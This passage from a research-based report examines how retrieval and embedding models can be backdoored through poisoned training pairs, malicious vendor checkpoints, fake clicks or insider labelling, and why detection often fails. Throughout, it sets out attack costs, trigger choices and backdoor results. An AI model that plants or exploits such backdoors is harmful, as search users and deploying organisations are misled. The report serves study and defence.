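| Query-writing model | Influence over its training or its published weights | Potentially every query | The model's developer, or someone looking for patterns in the queries |
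| Prompt or examples | Access to the code, or to the source of the examples | Every query | Anyone who reviews them |
| Relevance judge | Only a relevant page, to get past it | The planted pairs it should have removed | A developer who checks a sample by hand |

Planting a web page takes little effort, but it is an inefficient way to reach a large pipeline. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 167 hours to plant a thousand pages, which would produce ten pairs at the odds assumed earlier. That is nearly 17 hours per pair, unless a language model writes the pages. An attacker who already has access to a company's internal collection would have much better odds there.

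The attack is hard to trace because a language model that the developer trusts writes the query, which therefore lacks the author, date and score that a planted forum answer has. Unless the developer records where each seed document came from, little in the finished pair points to the attacker. The page may still be online, but it looks like an ordinary page with a recommendation.

Tateno lists IBM's training data as unreleased, but made all 1.15 billion of Bekko's first-stage pairs public, including the 160 million synthetic ones. One person reading the synthetic pairs at ten seconds each would need about 50 years without a break. Searching them for a particular brand or an unusually common phrase would be much quicker, but the searcher would need some idea of what to look for.

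## What could a vendor, contractor or insider do to outsourced fine-tuning?

Companies can adapt a general embedding model to their own products, manuals or support tickets, and some pay others to do part of the work. The people they hire already have access to the training pairs, the model or both, so they don't have to get a planted page past moderators and filters. A contractor who labels pairs can tamper only with the data, while a vendor who trains the model can also tamper with the weights.

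### Ways to outsource the work

Customers of a tuning service supply the training pairs. Google Cloud's *Tune text embeddings* requires a file of documents, a file of queries and a file of labels that say which documents are relevant to which queries. The job runs in the customer's own cloud project. Google's training code has permission to read the three files and write to an output folder, but not to change the three files. The customer's files therefore stay intact, although this doesn't prove that the training used only those files. NVIDIA's *Start an Embedding Model Customization Job* explains how to run a similar job on an NVIDIA model, and Yandex Cloud also lists tuning for embedding models.

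Other suppliers do more. Customers of Jina AI's *Auto Fine-Tuning* described a subject or gave a web address and received a finished model. The company advertised the service in 2024 and may no longer sell it. Lucidworks' *Custom embedding model training* uses records of visitors' activity on the customer's website, and questions and answers from its logs and forums.

A company that trains its own model can still hire contractors to judge which passages answer which queries, or start from somebody else's checkpoint. *Choose and Fine-Tune an Embedding Model*, on hamel.dev, recommends VespaEmbed, a free tool that lets a team pick a model from Hugging Face, upload its training pairs and train the model without writing code.

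| Arrangement | Who can change the pairs | Who can change the weights | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer uploads pairs to a tuning service (Google Cloud) | The customer's staff, and anyone else with access to its storage | The service, through its base model and training code | Its own pairs, the settings and the model's results |
| Supplier builds the pairs and trains the model (Jina AI) | The supplier | The supplier | The finished model, and the pairs only if the contract requires them |
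| Contractors label relevance | Each contractor, for their share; the labelling company, for all of them | The customer | Every label, but not always who chose it or why |
| Team downloads a checkpoint and tunes it (VespaEmbed) | The publisher, for the original training; the team, for its own | The publisher, then the team | Its own pairs and the weights, but often not the original pairs |

Access to the weights gives a customer limited help in finding tampering, because they are millions of unlabelled numbers. A download may also include other files that affect the results. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that changing only the accompanying code and configuration files can alter language models' displayed answers.

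### Small training sets need fewer poisoned pairs

Fine-tuning sets for a single company are tiny compared with the training sets in the earlier routes. MongoDB's *Fine-Tuning Embedding Models* says several thousand pairs are generally enough, and Fireworks AI, which also writes about tuning for customers, says most teams have a few thousand. Google's service accepts as few as 9 queries and at most 10,000.

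| Training set | Pairs | Number that makes up 9% | Share made up by 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's fine-tuning set (illustration) | 5,000 | 450 | 5% |
| A larger fine-tuning set (illustration) | 30,000 | 2,700 | 0.8% |
| LightOn, fine-tuning | 1.88 million | 169,000 | 0.013% |
| LightOn, pre-training | 665 million | 60 million | 0.00004% |

A contractor who spent a minute on each pair could label 2,700 pairs in 45 hours. The lowest poisoning rate that Long and colleagues tested for their grammar-error attack was 5 per cent. A forum user could not achieve that rate, but in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 pairs it amounts to only 250.

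The model also trains on each pair more times. Google's sample job runs for 1,000 steps with batches of 128, which is 128,000 examples in total. If the job used 5,000 pairs evenly, the model would train on each one about 26 times.

The poisoned labels could also end up in the customer's test data. Google's service sets aside some of the training labels for testing unless the customer provides separate test labels. If a contractor corrupted 5 per cent of the labels, about 5 per cent of the test labels would normally be corrupt too, and a model that learned the planted association would score higher on those labels.

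A few labellers can sometimes influence far more pairs than they see. *Scaling and Stabilizing Large-Scale Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2026) describes a product-search system whose developers trained a large "teacher" model on a small set of human judgements, then used it to help train a smaller model to assess relevance. The retriever learns from relevance labels as well as from customers' behaviour. If those labels come from the smaller model, a consistent bias among the human labellers could spread to products and queries they never judged. A few scattered bad labels would probably have little effect.

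Clop and Teglia's attack nearly always worked. A supplier that provides all the training pairs but leaves the training to the customer could attempt it if the supplier could also get one document into the customer's index.

### When the supplier controls the whole checkpoint

Xu and colleagues tested what a supplier could do by delivering a bad retriever and changing nothing else. The customer uses it to search its own unaltered documents. A language model acting as a search agent writes queries, reads the results, decides whether to search again, and then answers users' questions.

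For their main attack, the researchers fine-tuned two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones (9.1 per cent of the total). In each poisoned example, they paired a question containing the trigger with a passage that the original model had scored among the least relevant. They used three triggers ("author", "how" and a pair of hash signs) and trained a separate model for each.

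They measured the agent's answers with F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. These are the results for "author", with 1,000 questions from each test set:

| Test set and retriever | F1, original model | F1, backdoored model without trigger | F1, backdoored model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.51 | 53.99 | 25.62 |
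| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.01 | 51.10 | 26.58 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.21 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.28 | 69.98 | 46.79 |

Across all three triggers, the backdoored models stayed within 1.92 points of the originals on clean questions, and some scored slightly higher. Adding the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

Users could also trigger the backdoor by accident. On 90 unmodified questions that already contained "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers.

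In a second attack, Xu and colleagues trained the retrievers to return an existing article about Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained "author". For at least 99.8 per cent of those questions, the article appeared among the top three results in every round of searching, even though the agent kept changing its queries. It appeared at least once for only 1.8 to 2.7 per cent of clean questions.

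A third attack made the agent keep searching. At its highest setting, it raised the average number of searches by 78 to 88 per cent and the waiting time by 80 to 126 per cent, so the customer would pay more and get worse answers.

The supplier has much more power than a contractor who can only edit pairs, because it can change the weights in any way, decide how heavily the malicious examples count during training, and prepare them using recorded searches. A contractor who submitted the same 2,752 examples would depend on the customer's training settings. The customer could also look through the examples and might wonder why so many questions about authors had irrelevant passages. A customer who receives only a checkpoint never sees the examples. No published experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of access using the same backdoor.

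### Clean fine-tuning may not help

A team might train a downloaded checkpoint further on its own pairs, hoping to overwrite anything harmful. Xu and colleagues tried this with 27,500 clean examples, and it made little difference. After five passes, the E5 model's F1 on questions with the trigger went from 25.62 to 25.46 on HotpotQA and from 46.71 to 47.50 on TriviaQA. Training for up to 30 passes brought no consistent improvement, and neither did first removing the 30 per cent of weights closest to zero.

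The clean examples came from training data made for this kind of retriever, so a company's own manuals or support tickets might have a different effect. But most companies would have far fewer than 27,500 pairs, so they would have less chance of overwriting a backdoor.

*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, found the same problem in code encoders, which turn program code into embeddings. The attacker publishes a poisoned encoder, and users fine-tune it for their own tasks on clean data, so checking that data would not reveal the backdoor. Across three encoders and three programming tasks, the fine-tuned models produced the attacker's chosen output for an average of 91.62 per cent of inputs containing the trigger, while ordinary performance fell by 1.26 per cent.

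The encoders resemble text embedding models, but ranking passages from a large collection differs from producing one chosen output. Xu and colleagues' experiment is therefore more direct evidence for retrievers, although it tested fewer models and tested clean fine-tuning with only one trigger.

### Could a vendor hide a backdoor completely?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a customer could rule out a backdoor by examining the model a vendor delivers. Its theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans.

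An honest vendor returns a classifier *h* that answers 1 or −1. A dishonest one returns a different classifier, *h̃*, and keeps a secret key *k*. With the key, the vendor can change any input *x* slightly to get the opposite answer:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x;\,k), \qquad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

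One theorem shows that a vendor can add a hidden backdoor to a model regardless of how it was trained. The theorem assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The vendor adds a check for a digital signature made with a secret key. When an input contains a valid signature, the check overrides the model's normal answer. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers has no practical way to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

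Another theorem holds even if the customer has all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and it covers only a simple type of network whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The vendor tampers only with those numbers and trains the rest of the network honestly on the customer's data.

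Neither theorem directly covers embedding models, which return a vector rather than a category. The signature method could probably be adapted, since the check could override a vector as it does a category. A customer who can only send text to a hosted model then couldn't find the backdoor by testing, but someone with the weights might notice the added check. The method would also be a poor way to influence ordinary searches, because nobody would type a valid signature by accident. The lattice theorem doesn't apply to current retrievers, whose developers start from a trained language model and train it further. Goldwasser and colleagues call the lattice construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

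They also proved that a vendor can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary further training has no effect on it. A customer who tried to fine-tune a whole model built this way would probably notice that nothing had changed.

A customer could ask for a cryptographic proof that the vendor followed the agreed training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. This approach works when the vendor only provides computing power, but it is much harder when the customer is paying for the vendor's expertise and lets the vendor choose the data and method.

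Someone who can change only labels can't hide a backdoor this thoroughly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this using the fact that training a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples is a way of learning the trigger. An investigator with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard for the investigator to learn, ordinary training can't plant it either. In experiments on four language models, both the attacker and the investigator succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

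A customer might still not catch a dishonest labeller, because the investigator needs examples of triggered inputs and a customer who suspects nothing has no reason to look for them. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write specially designed texts as well as label them, and Kaneko did not test retrievers.

### Search logs and clicks

Ordinary users can also influence training pairs when a company learns from its search logs. *PAIR* (2026) describes a LinkedIn system for recommending people. When a user clicks on a candidate, that candidate becomes the positive half of a training pair, and other candidates the system had selected serve as negatives. *Retail Product Search* (2026) reports that Target builds training labels for its product search from customers' behaviour. *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval* (2026) reports that Walmart combines behaviour with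 relevance scores to train its retriever for sponsored products.

A seller could therefore pay people to search for descaling tablets and click on its brand. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) links attacks of this kind to click farms, businesses that sell fake clicks. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023) simulates malicious participants clicking on irrelevant documents to damage a ranking model that many users train together. Both papers study systems that learn to rank results from clicks, so they don't show how many fake clicks it would take to change an embedding model.

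People can click only on results they see, so the seller's product must already rank fairly high. Popular searches also attract many genuine clicks, which dilute the fake ones. Rare searches would be easier to influence. If real customers clicked on a result 20 times a month, 30 fake clicks would make up 60 per cent of that month's total. Walmart's relevance scores should reduce the effect of clicks on unrelated products, but not of clicks on a product that matches the search.

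Clicks can also reach a model much faster than forum posts. *Hybrid GPU-CPU Retrieval for Personalized Search at Ultra-Large Scale* (2026) describes a retriever trained on search logs and a ranking model trained continuously on logs that are refreshed daily. Fake clicks could reach the ranking model within days. An employee or supplier who processes the logs could edit the records directly.

### Breaches and misconduct

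There appears to be no public case of a supplier deliberately poisoning a retriever. But data suppliers have had serious failures of security and quality control.

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI services. The versions, available for about 40 minutes, were designed to steal passwords and access keys. They affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach exposed about four terabytes of data. It may also have revealed how Mercor's clients select and label their training data.

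The reports describe stolen data, not altered labels. Hugging Face likewise found no tampering with public datasets after an intrusion into its own systems. But some stolen keys might also let an intruder change a supplier's stored data.

*Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors submitted gibberish, incorrect information and text written by ChatGPT. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many of these people still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had safeguards that removed spam before customers received the data.

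These contractors seem to have wanted easy money, and nothing suggests they were trying to plant a backdoor. But if reviewers missed gibberish, they would probably also miss a plausible label that favoured one company.

In the clearest case of deliberate interference, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and that some claims about the damage were exaggerated. The case shows that an intern can have enough access to disrupt training, though planting a backdoor that nobody notices is harder.

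### What might deter a supplier?

A customer can sue a vendor or contractor under their contract. ByteDance demanded more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) from its former intern (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). A customer with a poisoned retriever might have a weaker case, because it would have to show that a bad label was deliberate when honest labellers make similar mistakes. Contractors in other countries may also be hard to pursue.

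Records of contractors' work could connect a suspicious label to a person and a work session. Scale AI kept spreadsheets that rated individual contractors and marked some of them as "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Lawsuits reported by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre allege that Mercor monitors contractors' computers and shares the data with clients, which Mercor disputes. Such records are less of a deterrent to someone using a false identity, and they don't help a customer who receives a finished model without the training pairs.

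Reputation is only a partial deterrent to sabotage. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach and had not resumed it by July. Even so, Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 70 per cent from a year earlier to $614 million, according to figures from The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). But customers would probably be less forgiving of deliberate sabotage than of a break-in. About 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in that period came from companies that build AI models, so it would have a lot to lose if they stopped trusting it.

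A large supplier therefore has strong reasons not to poison its customers' models, even though it may have the best opportunity. Its employees and contractors may not share those reasons, especially if they are about to leave or a competitor is paying them. An anonymous publisher of a free checkpoint has even less to lose, because they have no contract or revenue and can replace their account in minutes.

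## Would anyone notice poisoned pairs, or a model trained on them?

Developers can check for tampering in the training pairs before training and in the model afterwards. Most tests are designed to catch something unusual, such as garbled text or a passage that doesn't match its query. A poisoned pair whose passage does match its query, such as a question about descaling kettles with a helpful answer that recommends one brand, may contain nothing unusual.

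### Screening the text

Perplexity, which E5's developers used to filter web pages, depends on how probable a language model finds each word, given the words before it. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of word *i* in a text of *n* words, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A 100-word passage in which every word has a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Replacing one word with a string that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 22. Screening whole texts by perplexity can therefore easily miss a single strange word. ONION, which *CodePurify* (2024) uses for comparison, looks for individual words that seem out of place by deleting each word in turn and checking whether the rest becomes more predictable.

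Long and colleagues tested perplexity-style screening on passages that their grammar-error attack planted in the searched collection, but not on training pairs. Screening with the language model GPT-2 could not separate 100 passages containing mistakes from 210,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages, although it easily detected the unnatural text from an earlier attack. A filter based on the length of each passage's vector didn't work either. Screening would probably do no better on the poisoned training pairs, which contained the same kinds of mistakes.

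Duplicate removal catches attackers who carelessly reuse text. Software finds exact copies by computing a hash of each text, and near copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. An attacker who posts the same answer 250 times may end up with one training pair, but 250 differently worded answers would all survive. Counting how many queries share a passage might expose an attack like Clop and Teglia's, which paired many queries with one document. The developer would have to allow for legitimate repetition, because datasets such as SQuAD contain several questions about each paragraph.

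### Looking for pairs that don't fit

Other methods convert each example into a vector and look for unusual patterns. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) predicts a caption's vector from its picture and flags the pair if the real caption's vector is far from the prediction. Like E5's consistency filter, it looks for mismatched pairs, so a poisoned pair whose halves match would probably pass.

Outlier detection looks for examples with few close neighbours. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested several versions on image-text data. One of them, the simplified local outlier factor, gives example *q* the score

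$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where *N<sub>k</sub>(q)* is the set of the *k* examples nearest to *q*, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the distance from an example to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for *q* and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, *q* scores 3. An example in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

This method worked well even when only 0.01 per cent of the pairs were poisoned. Huang and colleagues could clean CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. But they mostly studied triggers placed in images, and the poisoned examples had unusually few other examples near them. A planted answer about kettles would have many genuine ones around it, so it would probably be much harder to find this way.

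Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need a model already trained on the suspect data. Activation clustering records the model's internal activity for each example, splits the examples into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. The idea is that a poisoned example may produce the same output as a clean one for a different reason, the trigger.

Spectral signatures instead look for a shift that the poisoned examples share. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) adapted the method to program code. In its basic form, each example gets the score

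$$s_i = \big((\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)^2$$

where **h**<sub>i</sub> is the example's vector inside the model, **μ** is the average vector, and **v** is the direction in which the vectors vary most. If the trigger pushes all the poisoned examples the same way, they should get the highest scores.

Researchers developed these methods for classifiers, and Huang and colleagues point out that many such methods rely on class labels, which contrastive training data doesn't have. A trigger may well be the largest source of variation within a single class, but in a mixed collection of retrieval pairs, the largest source could be language, subject or length.

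### Results on code-search data

The best direct evidence comes from code search, where each training pair consists of a description and a piece of code. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) compared its method, KillBadCode, with three others. The researchers poisoned 1 per cent of the 251,820 training pairs in the code-search dataset. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Method | Poisoned snippets found | Clean snippets wrongly flagged | Time |
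|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 16.79% | 26.75% | 7 h 44 min |
| Spectral signatures | 7.42% | 8.89% | 7 h 42 min |
| ONION | 43.12% | 79.54% | 43 h 18 min |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 6.12% | 43 min |

The first three methods flagged clean snippets more often than poisoned ones, so choosing snippets at random would have worked at least as well. For three of the five attacks, the clustering and spectral results are identical to figures in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), so the two papers are not fully independent evidence. Spectral signatures were also weak in *BadCS* (2023), which tested a different attack on code search, catching at most 28.85 per cent of the poisoned examples.

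KillBadCode learns what ordinary code looks like from about 2,000 clean snippets. Like ONION, it measures how much more predictable a snippet becomes without each token, but it adds up the results over the whole dataset. A token that looks slightly odd in thousands of snippets then stands out more than one that looks very odd in a single snippet. KillBadCode removes every example that contains any of the ten most suspicious tokens. It still found about 94 per cent of poisoned code-search snippets when the researchers chose more natural-looking triggers.

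An answer that recommends a well-known brand in ordinary English has no such token. The researchers tried a common word, "get", which appears in 61.48 per cent of the Python snippets. It kept the code looking natural but made a poor trigger, because it also appeared in so many clean training examples. An attacker who uses a whole subject as the trigger may not face this trade-off.

Li and colleagues also tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and KillBadCode, apparently on the insecure snippets planted in the searched collection. Spectral signatures found none of them. Clustering found 55 to 75 per cent, depending on the target word, and KillBadCode found 55 to 70 per cent. The study doesn't report how many clean snippets each method flagged, so those percentages are weak evidence of accuracy. KillBadCode never flagged the actual triggers, and it flagged the same tokens as suspicious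 in a completely clean collection, so its detections were accidental.

People did not do much better. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, two groups of three computer science students looked for triggers in sets of 100 code snippets, 25 of them poisoned, and decided by majority vote. The groups found 92 and 100 per cent of the poisoned snippets from a crude earlier attack, but only 32 and 40 per cent of those from the paper's own attack, which changed the name of a function or variable. The students knew that some snippets were poisoned and had seen examples of triggers from other fields, so an unsuspecting reviewer would probably find fewer.

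The planted behaviour may not be visible in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues poisoned less than 0.005 per cent of a language model's training tokens and taught it secret responses to secret prompts that never appeared in the training text. They did not test a retriever, but their result suggests that searching the data for an attacker's message could miss some attacks.

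### False alarms in a large dataset

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* reports that 94.76 per cent of the code-search snippets flagged by KillBadCode were poisoned. That figure fits a test with roughly equal numbers of poisoned and clean snippets. If 1 per cent of the snippets were poisoned, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only about 14 per cent of the flagged snippets would be poisoned.

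The problem grows as poisoned pairs become rarer. If a detector finds a share *r* of the poisoned pairs, wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones, and the poisoning rate is *π*, then

$$\text{share of flagged pairs that are poisoned} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to an imaginary detector that finds 90 per cent of poisoned pairs and has a 1 per cent false alarm rate. That is far better than most of the methods above. The last column assumes that a person takes ten seconds to check each flagged pair.

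| Training set | Poisoned pairs | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Poisoned share of flagged pairs | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, pre-training (270 million) | 27,000 | 24,300 | 2.7 million | 0.9% | 7,600 hours |
| E5, pre-training (270 million) | 250 | 225 | 2.7 million | 0.008% | 7,500 hours |
| LightOn, fine-tuning (1.88 million) | 188 | 169 | 18,800 | 0.9% | 53 hours |
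| A company's fine-tuning set (5,000) | 250 | 225 | 48 | 83% | 45 minutes |

A company that checks its contractors' work could get a useful answer within a few hours, but a reviewer of E5's pre-training data would have to read about 12,000 flagged pairs to find one of the 250 planted ones.

A developer could also delete every flagged pair without reading them. Losing 1 per cent of the data would hardly matter to a team like E5's, which already discarded four-fifths of its pairs. Deletion could stop an attack, but the developer would never learn that there had been one. It might also remove legitimate text on rare subjects or in smaller languages. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for poisoned image-text data, treats its first selection as provisional because any cutoff can include clean outliers and miss poisoned examples.

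### Why benchmark scores reveal little

A backdoor barely affects a benchmark score if few of the test queries contain the trigger. If one query in 10,000 contains it, complete failure on that query lowers the average by at most 0.01 percentage points. If the attacker wants to promote a new passage, the benchmark can't show the model retrieving it, because the passage won't be in the benchmark's collection.

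Li and colleagues' backdoored retrievers even had a higher mean reciprocal rank than their clean one on queries without the chosen word. This measure gives 1 point when the correct result comes first, half a point when it comes second, and so on. The clean retriever averaged 0.614 and the backdoored ones 0.657 to 0.669. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, the stronger version of the attack lowered the average only from 0.9277 to 0.9233. A developer could easily mistake a drop that small for normal variation between training runs.

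Developers can detect clumsy attacks with benchmarks. *DisarmRAG* (2025) compared several ways of tampering with a retriever. The crudest reduced the share of relevant passages among the top 100 results by 77.10 per cent on FEVER, a drop no developer would overlook. But the paper's own method largely preserved normal performance.

### Searching for the trigger

A customer who has the model's weights can search for a trigger directly. They add the same candidate word to a sample of ordinary queries and recompute the vectors. If the word moves the vectors of unrelated queries towards the same few passages, it may be a trigger.

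Trying every possible trigger quickly becomes impractical as triggers get longer. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 100 sample queries, testing every single token means encoding a manageable 3 million short texts, but testing every pair of tokens means encoding 90 billion. Practical methods narrow the search to promising candidates by using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. These methods might still miss a trigger that isn't a fixed string, such as a medical topic or a grammar mistake.

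The tester also has to decide what a suspicious result looks like. A trigger in a ten-category classifier can push inputs towards only ten answers, while a retriever may have millions of passages it could return. Ordinary words can also have strong effects. Adding "recipe" to almost any query, for example, should bring up recipes.

Xu and colleagues measured how well seven detectors separated queries with the trigger from clean ones on their backdoored retrievers. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 50 (perfect separation), spectral signatures averaged 46.5 for the attack that hid useful evidence. Two trigger-search methods scored 38 and 40, and the weakest detector scored 11. These results look much better than those for code-search data, but a real customer wouldn't have queries already marked as triggered. The scale also ignores direction, so a customer couldn't tell from a high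 score whether unusually high or unusually low readings are suspicious. A supplier who controls the checkpoint can weaken some detectors' signal before delivery.

### Testing the retriever's behaviour

A customer can test a retriever's behaviour without access to its weights by running searches on subjects that an attacker might target, such as brands or medical conditions, and comparing the top results with those of another retriever. A person then has to judge whether any large difference looks suspicious. Two retrievers trained on the same poisoned dataset might return similar results, so the comparison works best when their training data has little in common.

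The rarer the trigger, the more queries a tester needs. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one query with the trigger, a tester needs about 3/*p* random queries, where *p* is the share that contain it. Xu and colleagues' trigger "author" occurred naturally in 30 of 1,000 questions in one test set and 8 of 1,000 in another, so about 100 questions would be enough for the first and 375 for the second. A brand name found in one query in 100,000 would require about 300,000.

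Rewording queries can expose some triggers. When Long and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase queries that contained grammar mistakes, the attack's top-five success rate fell from 6.59 to 0.10 per cent, slightly below the rate for clean queries. A customer could therefore look for such triggers by comparing results before and after rewording. Rewording every live query would add cost and delay, and might change the query's meaning. It also wouldn't help against Clop and Teglia's attack, because rewording a question about Alzheimer's disease doesn't change its topic.

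Counting how often each document appears in search results may be the easiest test. The retrievers that Xu and colleagues trained to promote an article about Pavia Cathedral occasionally returned it for clean questions too, which the original retrievers never did. A customer who listed the most frequently retrieved documents might well notice the article. Some documents appear for many unrelated queries even in models that haven't been poisoned, so a high count would justify investigating but wouldn't prove an attack. The test also wouldn't reveal a backdoor that only lowers the ranking of useful documents.

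### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished AI models. The US standards agency NIST hosted a public leaderboard and helped evaluate the results. TrojAI's test rounds covered image recognition, language and other tasks, but none appears to have tested retrievers.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis checks a model's internal numbers for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the tester has similar models to compare, but it works much less well on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, the kind of search described above, needs far more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful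 approach, especially as the models grew.

Detection methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work. Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. A detector may therefore find a real weakness in a model that nobody attacked.

In one experiment on 40 language models, researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise from a model's internal activity when its backdoor was active. The median score was 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But they had to supply examples containing the trigger, which a customer with an unfamiliar checkpoint doesn't have.

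According to the report, completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem, even after someone has found it. The report also describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Many embedding models are much smaller and should be easier to examine, but those built from large language models may have the same problem.

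Because of these limits, Reese and colleagues' official advice is to have a dedicated team or certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems. They also recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering while it runs, and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. The programme deliberately left out methods for finding poisoned training data, so its advice on data is general. It also acknowledges that no single organisation can fully check all the public datasets and models it uses.

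### Has anyone found a poisoned retriever?

The intrusion at Hugging Face, the theft of data from Mercor and the sabotage by a ByteDance intern all involved access to AI data or training, but none is a confirmed case of someone backdooring a deployed retriever through its training data.

In the closest documented example, Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M dataset because they were testing a backdoor detector. A popular image-text encoder released by the open-source project OpenCLIP had learned the same backdoor from the data.

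A lack of reported attacks would be strong evidence only if people were likely to discover and report them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone runs a suitable test on a poisoned retriever, a 20 per cent chance that they recognise the result as deliberate, and a 50 per cent chance that they publish it. The chance of a report is then 2 per cent. If ten such retrievers were in use, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none would be reported (0.98<sup>10</sup>). If each had a 50 per cent chance of being reported, that chance would be only 0.1 per cent.

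These probabilities are invented, and the real ones must vary with the attack. Developers would probably notice a crude attack that ruined benchmark scores or filled a dataset with strange words, so the lack of reports is reasonable evidence that such attacks are rare. It is much weaker evidence that attacks using a few hundred well-written recommendations are rare.
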